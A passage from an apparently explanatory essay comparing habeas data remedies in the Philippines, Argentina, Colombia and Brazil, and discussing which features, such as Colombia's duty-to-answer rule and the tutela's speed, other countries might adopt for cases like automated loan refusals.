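In *Vivares* the court confirmed that the writ is not limited to killings and disappearances, and that a defendant needn't be in the business of collecting data. But a refused borrower would have the same difficulty as the electricity company's employee, because being refused a loan doesn't normally threaten anyone's life, liberty or security. Roxas's case shows another problem, because she had to prove that particular officials held records about her, which is often what a habeas data claimant is trying to find out. Argentina's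 statute deals with this better because it requires judges to take a broad view of the claimant's reasons for thinking that a database holds information about them.

### Which features could another country copy?

A duty to answer is the easiest rule for other countries to copy, because it needs only a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Colombia has the strongest version, which treats an unanswered claim about credit data as accepted. A legislature could apply the same rule to automated refusals, so that a bank that ignored a request for review would have to reconsider the application. The rule would need an exception for fraud, because otherwise fraudsters could benefit when a bank is slow to answer.

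Whether habeas data reaches private companies also depends mainly on how the law is drafted. Colombia covers them by allowing a tutela against any private body that has received a habeas data request. A country that copied Argentina's phrase "intended to supply reports" or Brazil's "public character" would inherit decades of argument about which databases the law covers.

Low cost and speed are harder to reproduce elsewhere because they depend on the courts. The tutela is quick because judges must give it priority over almost everything else. People file hundreds of thousands every year, and someone has to pay for the judges' time. A court system with a two-year backlog could adopt the ten-day deadline and routinely miss it. The Colombian system also includes the threat of arrest for contempt and a constitutional court that picks cases for review, which a data protection statute can't supply.

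The same legal wording may produce different results in different countries. Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance*, compared 21 data protection laws and interviewed 70 legal experts. They found that consent is a common requirement but the right to erasure differs, for instance between Chile and the EU.

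In the Buenos Aires case, the city's procedural code let the judge gather evidence on the court's own initiative, and the judge used that power to seize the system's data. Without that power, the court would have had to rely on the officials' word that the system searched only for fugitives.
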